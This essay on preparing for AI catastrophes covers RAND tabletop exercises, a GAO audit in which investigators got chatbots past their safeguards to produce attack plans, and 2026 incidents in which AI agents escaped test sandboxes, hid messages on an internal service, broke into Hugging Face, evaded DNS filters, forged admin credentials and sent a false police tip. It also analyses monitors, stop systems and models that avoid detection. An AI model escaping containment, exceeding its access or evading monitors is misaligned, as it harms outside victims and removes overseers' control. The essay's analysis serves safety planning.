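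*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, which began in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of people with government experience, and nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts. The results are therefore better evidence of what informed people notice than of what a real cabinet would do.

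In the first turn, a cyberattack has taken over self-driving cars, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible.

Every group got stuck on the question of who was responsible, because they favoured incompatible responses to the different possible attackers. If China had done it, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilise forces around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system was acting on its own, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They could agree on some measures whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

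The participants could take those no-regret measures without estimating probabilities, but the rest of the decision depended on the odds. Suppose that mobilising would leave the United States $300 billion better off than cooperating if China was responsible, and $700 billion worse off if it was not. The expected gain and loss are equal at a 70% chance of Chinese responsibility (0.7 × 300 = 0.3 × 700), so mobilising would make sense only if the chance was higher.

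In the second turn, a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. They do not communicate and have no known motive.

| Problem | Groups that discussed it | Where the discussion ended |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down selected machines | All four | They doubted that the government could do it, and did not know which machines to choose |
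| Attacking the AI agents | All four | They suggested everything from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic-pulse weapons, but were unsure how to do it |
| Working with China | All four | They wanted a private channel that diplomats had set up beforehand |
| Guiding the public | Two | They disagreed about what civilians should do |
| Communicating when networks are compromised | One | They wanted a separate, secure system |

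Participants disagreed sharply about what civilians should do. Some wanted people to destroy robots and vehicles that could become dangerous, as a kind of civil defence. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck equipment needed for the response. Both groups agreed that the government would need a good message but did not settle what it should be.

A government that has agreed on a message also needs a way to send it. Smith and colleagues list public messaging and secure communications as separate needs, but they are hard to separate in this scenario because the AI agents have probably compromised much of the telephone network and the internet. Officials might have to rely on broadcast radio or on people knocking at doors, like the volunteers who carry cyclone warnings in Bangladesh. Only one group in four noticed the communications problem. The participants were sitting in a room where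 they could hear one another, and organisers could make the test harder by splitting them up and cutting off their phones halfway through.

### Gaps that recur in other scenarios

RAND has also published results from scenarios without robots. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In this scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several states and groups race to acquire similar weapons.

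RAND's European branch ran exercises in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with help from Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government funding, for cyberattacks on a huge scale. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so the government lost the influence it had through FlowGPT's developer.

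Many participants could not judge what they were facing. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding. They had no agreed threshold for escalation, and because they could not assess the model independently, they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. They also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they struggled to decide what to protect first. The Americans in the Moonshots exercises also had trouble deciding whether to believe the company's announcement.

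In the Moonshots exercises, participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who worried most about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. This disagreement is about which danger matters more, so better information would not have settled it, and it could persist after many more exercises.

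Participants in the pandemic scenario ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as their most important need, which fits the COVID-19 evidence on early detection. Such surveillance already exists and could be improved, whereas participants facing rogue AI agents wanted means of attack that nobody could describe. Similarly, the pilot ratings by Mengesha and colleagues showed a much larger gap in readiness for loss of control than for biological attacks.

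What to tell the public remains unsettled, but participants in the European exercises found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. For example, a hospital can act on advice about which software to disconnect, while a general warning about AI might only frighten its patients.

These gaps are more believable because they appeared across countries and scenarios. But the exercises are not independent, because RAND built them all on one method and its American observers look specifically for capabilities and plans that participants lack.

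### What the companies rehearse

AI companies are also preparing for a major incident, though mainly for its political consequences. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios on 9 October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. The executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water.

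The planners assume that Democrats would quickly try to shut AI down but would find it difficult, partly because the economy now depends heavily on building AI infrastructure and anyone can already download many capable models. The work includes worst-case scenarios, but it mainly focuses on educating members of Congress. The executives know that regulation cannot pass now, and they want to influence the laws that politicians would seek afterwards.

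That would prepare for a backlash but do little to keep the water running. It could still have some public value, since Congress may write a bad law if it starts learning about AI in the week after a disaster, though the companies have an obvious interest in what Congress learns.

OpenAI told Axios that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, and that it does not treat them as inevitable. The statement does not specify whether staff practise stopping an agent, warning the owners of affected systems or calling the authorities. Anthropic declined to comment.

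Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. They spoke anonymously and did not define "major" precisely, so their prediction is weak evidence, but unlike a forecast for 2100, it can be checked by October 2027. If executives share that expectation, they have good reason to rehearse containment at least as seriously as they rehearse for Congress.

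### Choosing what to train for

Fire and ambulance services also have to choose scenarios, usually without odds to guide them, and a recent audit gave them a new scenario to consider. In spring 2026, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested whether four of the most widely used chatbots would help someone plan an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that all four produced feasible plans after the investigators got around their safeguards. The information was not new, but each chatbot put it together in under 12 hours. According to GAO, such planning could otherwise take weeks or months.

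GAO tested a single branch of an event tree. Its investigators showed that an attacker could get a workable plan, but not how many people would try or how many could carry out the physical work. The investigators wrote the prompts themselves, so the four plans are not a sample of what real attackers want to do.

Politicians and responders reacted without waiting for the other branches. Senator Maggie Hassan said that if Congress did not act, it was "a question of when — not if" someone would use AI to plan and carry out a major attack (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*). Her wording almost exactly matches the saying Lakoff had noticed among preparedness experts two decades earlier. The same day, Carey (2026), in *GAO: AI-generated attack plans raise preparedness questions for first responders*, presented the matter to fire and ambulance crews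 as a question of what they should train on.

A fire chief can plan for much of an AI crisis by starting from its consequences. Crews treat the injured the same way whether a person or a chatbot wrote the attacker's plan, and a hospital without power needs the same generators whatever caused the outage. The chief can therefore keep the existing training for mass casualties and long power cuts, and look for what AI might change. If AI cuts planning from weeks to hours, one group could prepare several attacks at once. A useful new scenario might be two incidents on the same afternoon, when neighbouring departments are too busy to send help.

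Alvaro (2026), a deputy fire chief, makes a similar case in *Preparing for the incident we haven’t imagined*, drawing on the experience of 11 September 2001. Alvaro wants departments that can keep operating when critical systems fail, whatever the cause. At the national level, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, advise policymakers to expect attackers to use AI and to set up a process now for making decisions about it, although nobody knows exactly what such attacks will be able to do or when they will come.

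The odds matter again when training time is limited. A fire department with time for four large exercises a year would have to drop one, perhaps a drill for the house fires it fights every week, to add one for a double attack. That choice implies a judgment about how likely each event is.

### What a discussion cannot show

RAND's exercises open with an expert briefing the president's advisers. By that point, someone has noticed the attack, understood it and alerted the top of the government. In the overnight escape, the warning took nearly six hours to reach any federal official. A tabletop exercise for senior officials skips these steps, so it cannot show whether a warning would reach them.

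The designers also decide how bad the crisis is. By the second turn of Robot Insurgency, AI agents have already spread around the world, and many participants concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible. That conclusion largely follows from the scenario, as the vaccine shortage did in Dark Winter. If an agent had still been confined to one company's servers, the same participants might have been fairly optimistic. Smith and colleagues say they chose to emphasise loss of control because the danger might be so large.

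Other findings depend less on the scenario's plot. Participants did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first or how to do it, and this would have been true in a milder crisis too. But an agency may keep a list of priorities that they had not heard of, especially as two-thirds of them were analysts. Organisers should check each apparent gap with the responsible agency before reporting it as real.

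Four runs are also very few. Even if all four groups do something, the share of similar groups that would do it could be as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level (0.47⁴ is about 0.05). This calculation assumes that participants were picked at random and that every run used the same scenario, but RAND invited people with relevant experience and made small changes to the scenario between runs.

Participants in an exercise can ask for anything because they do not have to pay for it. Secure communications, backup systems and a team that can quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model all sound sensible in a crisis meeting, but a finance ministry cannot tell from a list of requests which item would prevent the most damage per dollar.

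RAND has proposed giving some participants in future runs a capability that earlier groups wanted, such as rapid attribution of a cyberattack, to see whether it helps. With enough runs, this could become a proper experiment. If 40% of groups agreed on a response within the two hours without rapid attribution, and 80% did with it, RAND would need roughly 25 groups of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is realistic for an organisation that has run hundreds of exercises. However, the experiment would measure whether groups agreed on a response, not whether the response was good.

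Organisers can at least state these limits clearly. *Examining Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity and Resilience*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's after-action report on a cyberattack exercise, lists some questions that the exercise was not designed to answer. A similar list would help readers of reports on AI exercises.

### Checking whether anyone acted

RAND's after-action reports describe what participants needed, and RAND can recommend that the government build, for example, a secure communications system. But it cannot set deadlines for agencies, so officials have to turn those needs into tasks with owners and dates. Even then the work may stall, as it did in Britain after Exercise Cygnus.

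Exercises can be followed by action that outsiders can check. Soon after Dark Winter, the US government committed itself to a national supply of smallpox vaccine, whose doses anyone could count, and in 2006 Congress passed a law to improve the country's medical response to emergencies. In a 2020 *Nature* article excerpted by the History News Network, Tom Inglesby, whose centre at Johns Hopkins University helped to lead the exercise, says that Dark Winter, a later exercise and the memory of the 2001 attacks encouraged Congress to act. Nobody can say how much the exercises contributed.

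CISA's playbook is a more modest result. It shows that the agency wrote down what it had learned, but not that a company would follow the instructions in an emergency. Convincing evidence that the gaps found in the AI exercises have been closed would usually come from watching people do the task.

| Gap | Weak evidence of a correction | Strong evidence of a correction |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed point at which an incident becomes a national crisis | Agencies publish a threshold | Duty officers who receive a new case separately reach the same classification within minutes |
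| Unreliable communications | Officials compile a contact list | They reach cloud companies and the public with mobile phones and the internet switched off |
| Dependence on the developer's account of its model | The developer promises to cooperate | Government staff assess an unfamiliar model by a deadline, without the developer's help |
| No way to shut down selected infrastructure | Operators name the systems they would disconnect | They disconnect one, run the service by hand and restore it safely |

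The strong evidence mostly requires functional or full-scale exercises, which cost more and can disrupt real services. A government could limit the cost by testing one step of the response at a time. It might have a developer send a staged alert to the federal duty officer one month, and have a cloud company search for a marked file the next.

Organisers should repeat each test later with a new scenario and, where possible, different staff. People who face the same escape twice may be faster only because they remember the answers. The organisers should also give no warning, since a duty officer who knows the call is coming at 8:00 will be waiting for it.

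## Whether a response could come in time

A drill might show that a federal duty officer answers the phone within three minutes, but those minutes matter little if the AI agent escaped six weeks earlier. The hardest objection to preparedness is that some AI catastrophes may be beyond stopping before anyone begins to respond. A response can prevent a harm only if

detection time + decision time + containment time < time until the harm is irreversible.

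Detection lasts from the start of the incident until a person or an automated system identifies it. The decision stage then lasts until someone with authority orders action, and containment lasts until the harm stops spreading.

In the overnight escape, the monitor flagged the connection at once, the engineer took half an hour to decide, and cutting the connection took seconds. If the agent needed only 20 minutes to upload the model's weights, she was ten minutes late. Responders could still meet a later deadline, for instance by finding the copy before anyone ran it. Most emergencies have several deadlines, so missing one does not make the response useless.

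### How long the responses of 2026 took

The break-in at Hugging Face began with ExploitGym, a test in which models must find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got out through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied their software packages. They left messages for one another there and made the service fetch web pages for them.

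OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and according to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July, engineers took it offline, blocked the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had found another way onto the internet.

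Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for answers to the test broke into Hugging Face and ran code on dozens of its servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, when agents were already attacking its research systems again. Staff connected the two events a day later.

Detection took 11 days, measured from 8 July. But the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, so slow detection was only part of the problem. Responders who understood what the agents were doing did not think it justified stopping a test, and the leaders who handled the July crash did not realize how important the message board was. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

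OpenAI was much faster on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, and used the gap to consult an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

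Anthropic took longer to find its incidents. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, while it was making up example tasks and performing them on random web pages. Anthropic noticed only in late September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police then found that their website had marked the tip as spam (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)), which had contained the harm before anyone knew about it.

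Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, such as a model getting around a fee that restricted access to data, and calls their real-world impact "minimal". Anthropic considers them less serious than four intrusions by Claude models into outside systems. In those four, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet.

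One of the four intrusions happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the set containing the January case. The company then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. A search like this helps a company warn victims and repair faults, but it comes months too late to contain an intrusion.

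### What a 35-second stop can do

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping models in its research clusters. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system breaks down. The table shows how much difference this would have made.

| Incident | Time to detect | Time from detection to stop | Total with a 35-second stop |
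|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model, 20 September | 15 minutes | 2 hours 33 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Hugging Face break-in, from 8 July | 11 days | About a day | About 11 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | About two months | Nothing left to stop | About two months |
| Claude's intrusion, January | About seven months | Nothing left to stop | About seven months |

The September response would have been nine times faster, and the others would hardly have changed. Even when everything works, the 35-second stop is only 1% of a response that can take just over an hour. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

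Whether an hour is fast enough depends on when the harm becomes irreversible, which nobody knows. If that happens at a random moment in the first ten days, a response that takes 11 days always fails, while one that takes 2 hours and 48 minutes, as in September, succeeds 99% of the time. If it happens at a random moment in the first four hours, the September response succeeds only 30% of the time and a one-hour response 75%. A faster response is at least as likely to succeed whatever the deadline, so a company can justify some improvement without a forecast. It may still need a forecast to decide how much to spend, since OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors.

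Automatic blocking can shorten all the steps at once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and then alerts a person. Ending one task by mistake does little harm, so the classifier can act on weak evidence. But it can block only what it detects, and a check for unexpected internet access might well have missed the false tip, because the model that sent it was supposed to be using real websites.

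Stopping a model leaves its earlier work in place. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Responders have to find such leftovers before they can consider an incident contained.

### Four catastrophes against the clock

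The 2026 incidents happened mostly on computers that a developer controlled or could examine afterwards. Larger catastrophes would involve different delays and responders.

| Catastrophe | Is there a recognisable start? | Longest delay | Can existing agencies act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Yes, but only after people fall ill | Detection, then making vaccines | Yes |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Usually, when a service fails | Containment and repair | Yes |
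| Loss of control | Sometimes, for instance when weights leave a company | Detection at first, then the decision to disconnect networks | Partly |
| Gradual seizure of power | No | Decision | Only if they stay independent |

In an engineered pandemic, starting early helps a great deal because infections multiply. If cases double every four days, finding the outbreak 20 days sooner means facing one thirty-second as many infections (2⁵ = 32). Health agencies can trace contacts and test patients without knowing whether AI helped to design the virus. Even after the virus has spread too far for contact tracing, vaccines and protective equipment can save many lives months later. But a disease that spreads undetected for weeks and kills most of the people it infects could overwhelm responders before a vaccine was ready, as could several diseases released in many cities at once.

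A cyberattack on the power grid becomes obvious when the lights go out, even if the attackers have been inside the control systems for months. Repair then takes up most of the response time. Suppose engineers need six days to restore power and hospitals have generator fuel for four. Patients will start to die two days before the power returns. The government could try to speed up the repair, but it could also store two more days of fuel. Backup supplies meet the timing condition by extending the deadline, which makes this catastrophe unusually well suited to preparation. AI agents could slow the repair by breaking back in, much as OpenAI's agents regained internet access a day after their tests resumed. Engineers may therefore need to rebuild systems separately before reconnecting them.

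Loss of control covers events of very different sizes. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed 130 works, identified 12 scenarios and compared them by severity and by how hard the harm would be to interrupt. It calls an event a "deviation" if the damage falls below the level American agencies treat as a national event. In a "bounded" loss of control, containment is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible. A "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. The incidents of 2026 look like deviations.

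In a bounded loss of control, how much responders have to do depends on how quickly someone notices. If an escaped model doubles its number of copies every day, responders who start within an hour have about one copy to find, while those who start after 11 days, the time OpenAI took in July, have about 2,000 (2¹¹ = 2,048), probably in several countries. Developers can stop copies on their own machines, but cyber agencies and cloud companies would have to find the others, and they have no dedicated reserve for that work. A model that is trying to hide will also delay detection and containment, which a virus or a broken transformer cannot do deliberately.

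A strict loss of control cannot satisfy the condition, since recovery is impossible by definition.

A gradual seizure of power has no obvious moment at which a response should begin. For example, a president could replace officials with AI agents one department at a time. Each step could be legal and save money, and newspapers could report all of them. Detection in the ordinary sense would be immediate, but citizens and judges could disagree for years about whether the steps amounted to a seizure. By the time most of them agreed, the officials who could have refused an unlawful order might be gone. The usual emergency agencies would be little help because the president commands them.

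Legislators could create a starting event where none exists naturally. For example, they might require a separate vote before the government lets AI systems order arrests or deploy troops. A court could then judge a definite breach instead of deciding whether a long series of lawful changes had gone too far. But such a law is mainly a form of prevention, because it works by keeping the president from getting that far.

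### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI's 35-second stop works because the model runs on OpenAI's computers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can save a copy, run it offline and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The company can't shut down these copies because they don't run on its computers. Stolen weights create the same problem, though fewer people have them at first.

A government could order websites to stop hosting the model file, which would slow its spread. But suppose 10,000 people have already downloaded it, and a campaign persuades 99.9% of them to delete it. Ten people would still have copies, and any of them could put the model back into circulation. If the goal is to get the model back under control, containment time is effectively infinite.

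This limit will soon apply to more dangerous models. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to become about as capable as the agents that broke into Hugging Face. People who run them will have no obligation to build anything like Control Room, and some will want their models to attack others.

Governments can still limit what the copies accomplish. Software companies can fix the flaws that a model would exploit, and laboratories can check who is ordering dangerous genetic material. Cloud companies can refuse to run large groups of attacking agents, though they cannot stop someone from using a few private machines.

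Much of this work has to happen before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that the world is in a "defender's window", a short period in which advanced AI can give defenders an advantage. It recommends that governments get such systems to defenders and require developers, hosting services and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI stands to gain from this advice because it sells the AI that defenders would use, but the reasoning about time seems right.

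Defenders must finish their repairs in the window between a closed model first showing a dangerous ability and a comparable open model appearing. Suppose that window is eight months for a dangerous hacking ability, and hospitals need 12 months to replace the software it can break into. They will be exposed for four months. Releasing the open model four months later would close the gap, and so would faster repairs. Delaying the release is a form of prevention, but it helps here by giving defenders time to prepare.

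### Whether smaller incidents give warning

Supporters of preparedness may hope that small incidents will show governments what to fix before a large one comes. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and changed its practices afterwards. It suspended one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also extended monitoring to all such training, and to evaluations, whenever a capable model could use tools. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September the company disclosed six more incidents and introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally.

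Later that month the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks and, according to the company's head of safety systems, "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says companies should have to document the safety of a training run before continuing it. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was training its most advanced models without live internet access. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

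Public policy has changed less. The Senate began investigating the Hugging Face breach, and federal agencies wrote the voluntary October guidance on control incidents. Most of the new safeguards therefore depend on companies continuing to pay for them when a rival is close behind.

The incidents give some evidence that OpenAI learned. Between July and September, the time it took to stop a model after it escaped fell from about 12 days to under three hours. But two incidents of different kinds are not enough to show a trend, and the automatic shutdown failed a month after the company announced its stricter safeguards. It is also discouraging that OpenAI received several warnings in the weeks before the July break-in and resumed the tests anyway.

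Suppose a smaller incident would precede 70% of possible catastrophes, and institutions would fix the underlying fault in time after half of those incidents. A government that waited for warnings would then avert 35% of the catastrophes. Better investigation of incidents could raise the share of faults fixed in time, but it would not prevent the 30% of catastrophes that come without warning.

The worst loss of control may be among that 30%. OpenAI's agents, which were trying to pass a test, wrote openly on a shared message board and crashed the service that carried it, leaving investigators plenty of evidence. A system trying to avoid being stopped would have reason to avoid both. Companies also fix the failures their monitors catch, so the remaining failures are increasingly those the monitors miss. A year with few detected incidents could mean that models have become safer or harder to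 catch. For this reason, Apollo Research argues that people would need assurance of safety in advance and could not infer it from an absence of incidents.

Other catastrophes may also happen without an earlier, smaller incident to learn from. An engineered pandemic could be its maker's first attempt. Small incidents can mislead people, because most end harmlessly. If a spam filter catches a false tip, managers may conclude that false tips will always be caught, much as the mild influenza pandemic of 2009 reassured British ministers.

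Apollo Research proposes watching for an earlier danger sign, called a "state of vulnerability". Society enters this state when an advanced AI system has, or could acquire, enough abilities, resources and permissions that a single malfunction could cause a bounded or strict loss of control. Apollo Research recommends that governments avoid or delay this state, partly by limiting what AI systems may do in places such as power stations and the military. This gives officials something to act on before any incident, but judging when society has entered the state is nearly as hard as forecasting the catastrophe itself.

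### Where preparedness works

Preparedness works best against cyberattacks on infrastructure. People notice these attacks quickly, agencies already know much of how to respond, and backup supplies can give them more time. Prevention still saves money and lives, but a government that failed to prevent an attack would have a realistic chance of limiting the damage.

Engineered pandemics and bounded losses of control need both prevention and a fast response. Controls on dangerous materials and models make it less likely that health agencies will face several outbreaks at once. Strong security keeps a model's weights on the developer's machines, where a fast shutdown can work. Without those measures, even a well-trained team that makes no mistakes could face too many infections or copies of the model to contain.

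Preparedness does not apply to an irreversible loss of control, so money for that danger should go to prevention, including systems that catch a dangerous action before it takes effect. A model that people can still switch off is a bounded case. Officials may not know during an incident which kind they face, so they should try to contain it even if they fear it is too late.

Countering a gradual seizure of power requires independent courts, limits on what AI systems may do for the state, and officials who can refuse an order. Emergency powers over computing could make such a seizure worse, since the person attempting it may control those powers.
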